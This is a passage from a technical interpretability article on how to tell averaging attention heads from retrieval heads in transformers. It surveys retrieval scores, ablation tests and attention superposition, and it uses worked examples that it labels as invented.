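| Small | 79.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Base | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 |

The smallest model gained the most, and the largest model's gain of 0.2 points could be chance. The small model also became more robust. Its accuracy rose from 27.2% to 32.3% on images altered to mislead it, and from 19.0% to 21.2% on a set of unusually difficult photographs. On ADE20K, where a model must label every part of a scene, its score rose from 43.3 to 43.9 after the longer of two training runs.

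In another variant, the researchers replaced one of the small model's learned attention heads with the equal average. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.1%, although the model had fewer parameters. So a model trained with one fixed averaging head can do at least as well as one whose heads are all learned. Averaging also helped more than taking the maximum. Adding the mean raised accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 for adding the largest value in each dimension.

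With the extra step, the learned attention became narrower, especially in the deeper layers. This suggests that some heads had been broad because the model needed an average, and that they could specialise once the extra step supplied it.

The researchers also argue that the models must strongly prefer broad attention, because equal weights are especially hard to learn. They reason that the softmax derivatives are largest at equal weights, so a single training step can upset them. This appears to contradict the weak training signal that Ramsauer and colleagues associate with broad heads, but the two groups measure the size of the derivatives differently. For equal weights on $n$ tokens, the matrix of derivatives has $n-1$ singular values of $1/n$. Their sum rises from 0.5 for two tokens to 0.99 for 128, while Ramsauer and colleagues' measure falls. Attention also starts out broad before training,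 so the high entropy alone is weak evidence of a preference. The accuracy gains and the narrower learned attention are better evidence.

The results don't transfer directly to the early heads of language models. Attention in these image models becomes broader with depth, and the added average helped most in the upper layers. In language models, broad heads have been reported mainly in the bottom layers.

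## Telling pooling from retrieval in a trained head

Broad attention alone doesn't show that a head is averaging. Head 10 in GPT-2's first layer, for example, spreads its attention widely but also favours copies of the current token. Researchers have mostly worked on finding heads that retrieve. Their methods are useful here, but a head with a low retrieval score isn't necessarily averaging. It could be idle, or it could always attend to the previous token.

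### The needle test and the retrieval score

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to score heads. One of its needles is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day in San Francisco.

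They check every head at each token of the model's answer. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and that token is the one the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, which they summarise as less than 5%. Between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. When they masked the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%. Masking random heads did much less damage.

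The share of heads that count as retrieval heads depends on the model's design and on the threshold. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained small models that divide the same number of attention parameters into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. With narrow heads, 4.2% passed the 0.1 threshold before training on long texts and 7.3% afterwards. With heads four times as wide, a similar number passed, but they made up about a quarter of the heads tested. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) kept the 0.1 threshold for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3 after pilot experiments.

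The score doesn't detect heads that retrieve information without copying it word for word. It also depends only on which token gets the highest weight, so a head that always puts 50% of its weight on a sink and 40% on the right token scores 0. A head with almost equal weights scores 1 if the right token's weight is always slightly higher than the rest.

Even similar scores can identify different heads as retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares a strict copying score with a looser one based only on whether the highest attention weight falls on the needle. Their rank correlation was 0.54 in an OLMo model.

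### Scores that use the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. Their score is the total attention that flows from the question to the relevant passages:

$$u_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t\in Q}\sum_{j\in E} a_{t\to j}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of question tokens, $E$ is the set of evidence tokens, and $a_{t\to j}$ is the head's weight on token $j$ when $t$ is the current token. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 heads that rank highest on this score were also in the top 32 on Wu and colleagues' score, though chance would give about one. Removing the top 32 on the new score made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the top 32 on Wu and colleagues' score had a much smaller effect.

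This score also rises with the length of the evidence. If the evidence fills 5% of the context, a head with equal weights scores 0.05, more than a head that puts 96% of its attention on a sink and the remaining 4% on exactly the right token.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, correct for attention that doesn't depend on the question. They run the same context again with an uninformative question and average the difference over $n$ examples:

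$$s_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_h^{(i)} - u_h^{(i,\varnothing)}\right)$$

where $\varnothing$ marks the uninformative question. They credit the idea to *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026). Exact averaging cancels out, whether over the whole context or a window, and so does constant attention to a sink. But the subtraction also cancels a head that always picks out the only number in a text, whatever the question is. A score of zero therefore fits several kinds of head.

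Wang and colleagues define retrieval heads as the top 5%, so that share is a convention in their work, but the heads they select do matter. When the researchers hid a spoken six-digit number in long videos, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B repeated it correctly 98.3% of the time. Removing its retrieval heads cut accuracy to zero, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%.

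Another choice is which tokens' attention to measure. In tests on four models that read images and text, *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports that attention from answer tokens identified more important heads than attention from question tokens. A head that retrieves only while the model writes its answer can score low if the measure covers only attention from the question.

### Different heads at different tokens

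All these scores are averages over many tests. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. The overlap between the active heads and a fixed top 20 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.35. The overlap between the heads active at consecutive tokens averaged 0.28.

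A single copy is weak evidence that a head does retrieval, because a broad head's highest weight can land on the right token by chance. Masking gives better evidence that the changing set of heads matters. The model did much worse when Lin and colleagues masked the heads that were copying at each step than when they masked the same number of heads from the fixed list.

For questions that require reasoning, one measure of retrieval is the share of attention that goes to the evidence after excluding sinks and nearby tokens. It detects retrieval even in a head that gives most of its weight to a sink, but it becomes unreliable when almost no attention is left after the exclusion.

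The table gives four scores for each of three invented heads. Each head reads 1,000 tokens, including 50 evidence tokens, one of which is the answer. When the question is uninformative, the second head puts all its weight on the sink, and the third weights all tokens equally.

| Score | Equal weights | 96% on a sink, 4% on the answer | Answer has twice the weight of any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
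| Copying | about 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to the evidence | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| The same, minus the uninformative question | 0 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Share of non-sink attention | 0.050 | 1 | 0.051 |

The copying score ranks the third head highest, although its output is nearly the value mean.

The choice of score matters more in long contexts. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a list of connections. As the list grew, accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, but the attention weight they gave it dropped sharply. A score based on rank would still detect these heads, but one based on total weight might not.

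### Reading the right token is not enough

Attention weights show where a head reads but not what it adds to the residual stream. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure how much each token's contribution raises the score of the correct answer:

$$\phi_j = a_j\, u_y\cdot W_O v_j$$

where $u_y$ is the vector with which the model turns its final residual stream into a score for the answer token $y$. They add up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtract the average contribution of the same number of other tokens. In their illustration, two heads read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first gives it a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing in the direction of the answer. The second has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3.

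To test the score, they gave each selected head a fixed average query, so that the head still attended to the context but its query no longer depended on the current token. On questions that require understanding the needle rather than copying it, doing this to the score's top 50 heads reduced the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0. Using the top 50 heads by the copying score instead reduced it only to 0.292. Heads chosen by a version of the score that used only the attention weights, but kept the comparison with the rest of the text, reduced it to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads chosen by that simpler version were the more important ones.

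The method measures only a head's direct effect on the final prediction. A first-layer head acts largely through the layers above it, so we can learn little about it from a score near zero. An averaging head would score low in any layer, because it gives a 20-token needle in a 2,000-token text only 1% of its attention weight.

A model can also fail to use what a head finds. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), the best head in each of four models identified the relevant picture out of ten between 79% and 84% of the time. The models answered yes-or-no questions about those pictures correctly only 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

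*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) uses interventions to choose retrieval heads, but then lowers the scores of heads with high attention entropy. This penalty avoids some false positives, but it can also exclude a head that retrieves while attending broadly.

### A test sequence for a single head

One can test whether a head pools or retrieves by changing its input vectors one at a time and comparing the results with what each kind of head would produce. The test should change these vectors rather than words in the text, because swapping words would also change the outputs of the lower layers. Above the first layer, it would then be unclear which change affected the head.

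The table gives the expected results for five kinds of head. The mixture is a head that averages over its context but gives a matching token extra weight. The last three rows describe the loss on ordinary text and on retrieval prompts, such as needle tests, assuming that the model uses the output of every head except the sink-bound one.

| Test | Global averaging | Windowed averaging | Sink-bound | Specific retrieval | Mixture |
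|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New query, same context | output unchanged | output unchanged | output stays short | another token's value | changes only if there is a match |
| Shuffle earlier tokens | weights stay equal | weights stay with positions | weight stays on the sink | weight follows the token | extra weight follows the match |
| Swap one token's value | any token has a small effect | only tokens in the window matter | almost no effect | large effect for one token | largest effect for the match |
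| Plant a matching token | ordinary weight | ordinary weight for its distance | weight stays on the sink | most of the weight | extra weight, but not most of it |
| Use the value mean | no change | loss may rise | loss may rise | rises most on retrieval prompts | rises mainly on retrieval prompts |
| Use a fixed positional pattern | no change | no change | no change | rises most on retrieval prompts | rises mainly on retrieval prompts |
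| Set the output to zero | loss rises | loss rises | little change | rises most on retrieval prompts | loss rises on both |

One test is to try query vectors from other texts while keeping the head's keys and values fixed. Any change in the output is a departure from averaging. The sample should include query vectors with unusually large norms, because these can make some broad heads selective.

**Shuffle.** Move the earlier tokens' vectors to other positions, leaving the sink and the current token in place. For a global average and for a retrieved token, the output stays the same, so it is the weights that distinguish them. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, formalise this test. A head is positional on an input if its scores stay with the positions, and symbolic if they move with the tokens. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$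 be the mean squared change in the score at a position when different tokens occupy it, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the mean squared change in a token's score when it moves. They prove that

$$\text{Var}(s) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

where $s$ stands for the scores of all tokens before the current one. If neither the token nor its position affects the score, all scores must be equal. The result also gives a practical threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, a 512-token average was accurate to within 10% of its text-specific part if the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less. Keeping $D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$ below 0.01 guarantees this for the tokens before the current one.

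Replacing $v_j$ with another value $v_j'$ while keeping the weights fixed changes the head's output by exactly $a_j(v_j' - v_j)$. We can already calculate this change from the weights, so we learn something new only by running the rest of the model on the changed output, which shows whether later layers respond to that token's content.

**Planting a match** means replacing a token in the context with one that fits the query, so that the context length stays the same. For a head that completes repeated phrases, a match is the token that follows an earlier copy of the current token. Planting several kinds of match is safer, because a head that usually attends to a sink token may respond only to a rare trigger.

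The fixed positional pattern used in substitutions is the head's own average weight at each distance, with the sink treated separately. Published substitution tests mostly used ordinary text or a few standard tasks rather than retrieval prompts.

### Why zero output belongs in the comparison

A head can pass the equal-weights test because it was already averaging or because the model doesn't need it. Setting its output to zero separates these possibilities. If $L$ is the loss, the share of the head's benefit that the value mean preserves is

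$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{mean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{learned}}}$$

When the denominator is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless, and either the head is idle on those inputs or other heads can replace it. You can't tell from attention weights alone whether the head is idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that different scores for inactivity identify different heads as inactive.

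Zeroing a head's output can exaggerate the head's importance if later layers rely on a constant part of that output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both the constant part and the part that varies, while mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, removes only the varying part. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses mean ablation for this reason. Mean-ablating the first-layer heads in its small model raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the model barely relied on how those heads' outputs varied with the input.

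Zeroing and mean ablation often agree for heads that respond strongly to a task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for school mathematics. Scores fell by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads still lowered scores by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large, so a small drop can't be interpreted without a comparison with random heads.

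### An invented head

A hypothetical head in a middle layer reads 500 tokens. On most text its scores are all equal. When a token matches the query, its scaled score is 5 higher than the others, which makes its weight $e^5 \approx 148$ times that of each other token.

Planting a match raises that token's weight from 0.2% to 22.9%. The effective number of tokens falls from 500 to about 19, but k90 hardly changes, from 450 to 436. If the values are independent, the relative error rises from 0 to about 5. When the experimenter shuffles the tokens, the extra weight stays on the match. Swapping the match's value moves the output by 23% of the difference between the old and new values, compared with 0.15% for any other token.

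These results suggest a mixture of pooling and retrieval. On prompts with a match, the copying score would be 1 even though the match gets less than a quarter of the weight. Adding a sink with a scaled score 5.5 above the ordinary tokens would drop the copying score to zero, because the sink would take 27% of the weight and leave the match with 17%.

The losses below are invented too. The text-independent average is the head's average output over many texts.

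| Head's output | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on retrieval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 3.000 | 1.20 |
| Value mean | 3.001 | 2.60 |
| Fixed positional pattern | 3.001 | 2.60 |
| Text-independent average | 3.012 | 2.70 |
| Zero | 3.020 | 2.75 |

On ordinary text, the head lowers the loss by 0.020, and the value mean preserves 95% of that benefit. Of that 95%, a constant vector would give 40 points, and the information specific to this text's average adds the remaining 55. On retrieval prompts, the value mean preserves only about 10% of a much larger benefit.

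### When only one value is non-zero

Suppose a head weights 200 tokens equally, but $W_V$ maps all but one of them to zero. The output is exactly the mean of the values, but that mean is just the remaining token's value divided by 200, so all of its content comes from one token.

By the definitions used here, this is an averaging head, and it doesn't perform specific retrieval, because no key matched a query. The values determine which token contributes, regardless of the query. Since only one token contributes on this text, the head doesn't pool here either. We can see this from the lengths of the contributions $a_i W_O v_i$, but not from measures of attention weights.

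Adding a second copy of the token to the context distinguishes an averaging head from a retrieval head. An averaging head weights all positions equally, so the second copy makes its output vector twice as long. A retrieval head divides its weight between the copies, so its output stays the same if their values are the same. On texts with many such tokens, the averaging head measures how common they are, which is a form of pooling.

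### Sharp on one input in a hundred

A head that attends broadly on 99% of inputs and selectively on 1% is an averaging head on ordinary text, but the rare inputs may account for most of its value to the model. Suppose replacing its attention weights with equal ones raises the loss by 0.001 on the common inputs and by 0.5 on the rare ones. The rare inputs then contribute 83% of the total increase in loss.

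Training can produce heads with a similar switch. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) trained a one-layer model on a task in which certain trigger tokens require copying an earlier token. The head attended to the token to be copied at a trigger and to a sink token otherwise. This shows how a head can switch to retrieval, though from a dormant state rather than from averaging.

Random sampling can only put an upper bound on how often a head switches to retrieval. A sample needs about 300 independent positions to have a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs at 1% of positions. If a head shows no retrieval at 10,000 positions, the true rate on that kind of text is probably below 0.03%. This bound doesn't apply to program code if all the samples came from novels. Planting matches and trying unusual queries is a more efficient way to search for a rare trigger.

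### Ten copies of one name

Suppose a name appears ten times, and a head gives each copy a tenth of its weight. If the query changes to another name, the weight moves to the copies of that name. The head therefore selects by content and also averages over the copies it selects.

The content of the average depends on the layer. In the first layer of a model with rotary position embeddings, all ten copies of the name have the same value, so averaging them gives the same output as retrieving one. In a higher layer, each copy may also carry information from the sentence around it, in which case the head retrieves the name and pools that information. This is close to the metastable state in the Hopfield account, where the output is the mean of a group of similar patterns.

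The output of such a head should be close to the mean over the ten copies, rather than the mean of the whole context. Swapping one copy's value should move the output by a tenth of the difference between the old and new values. Ordinary needle tests don't reveal this behaviour, since the needle appears only once.

### Broad heads that select together

Two heads can each stay close to the value mean and still single out a token together. Take the first and third heads from the earlier table. The first weights all 1,000 tokens equally, and the third gives token $k$ twice the weight of any other. If they have the same values, the difference between their outputs is about

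$$0.001\,(v_k - \bar v_{\text{others}})$$

where $\bar v_{\text{others}}$ is the mean of the other 999 values. If their output matrices are the same apart from opposite signs, the model receives only this difference. Large enough matrices can make it as long as an ordinary value. With independent values, the third head's relative error is only about 3%, so it passes a strict test for averaging.

Substituting equal weights in both heads on retrieval prompts would expose it, because the difference would vanish. Setting the other head's output to zero would be misleading. Nothing would then cancel the greatly enlarged mean from the third head, so the loss could rise enormously even though the missing head only averages.

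This extreme version is unlikely in practice. If the values share a component three times as long as their typical variation, rounding each head's output to the 16-bit format bfloat16 causes errors several times larger than the difference. Rounding would be less likely to hide larger preferences spread over more heads.

Researchers disagree about how often heads in language models share work this way, which they call attention superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats it as a hypothesis and notes that the researchers who proposed it later doubted their own toy example. There is some evidence from trained models:

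- *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a signal for questions that begin with "Which", to which three heads in one layer contribute.
- In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a small model learned to solve several regression tasks with three heads, one of which contributed positively to one task and negatively to another.
- In the small model of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), sharpening a single head's attention improved that head on its own but often made the whole network worse.

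None of these examples involves nearly equal weights. They do support replacing a layer's broad heads together as well as one at a time.

### A property of the head or of the inputs?

Pooling and retrieval are best understood as descriptions of how a head behaves on a particular set of inputs. The invented mixture averages on ordinary text and retrieves on prompts with a match, and neither result is more correct. Urrutia and colleagues define positional and symbolic behaviour for a single input, and *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) averages the scores over a stated set of inputs. Urrutia and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2b-it on a list of 256 people and their favourite colours. The heads shifted gradually between mostly symbolic and mostly positional behaviour depending on where in the list the person in the question appeared.

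Wu and colleagues come closer to treating retrieval as a fixed property of a head. They found 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K that were active in every context they tried. Retrieval scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in versions trained further. Wang and colleagues found that 69% to 83% of the top heads were the same for spoken and displayed numbers. Lin and colleagues object that a fixed list misses heads that matter only at particular tokens.

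These findings are compatible because a head's average score can be stable across similar tests even if the active heads change from one token to the next. A fixed list can be enough to choose heads for faster text generation, but claiming that a head never retrieves requires ruling out rare cases where it does.

GPT-2 small may have few heads with a single role. Ferrando and colleagues cite an analysis of the ten most prominent features in each head, which found that only about 10% of heads did just one kind of task.

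It may be possible to prove that a first-layer head averages on every text. With rotary position information, each of its scores depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them. If the scaled scores for any current token never differ by more than $R$, no weight over $N$ tokens can exceed $e^R/N$, which for $R = 0.1$ is about 1.1 times an equal share. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, checking this means computing scores for 2.5 billion pairs at each distance, a large but finite calculation. In higher layers, the vectors depend on the whole preceding text, so there is no comparable list of cases to check.
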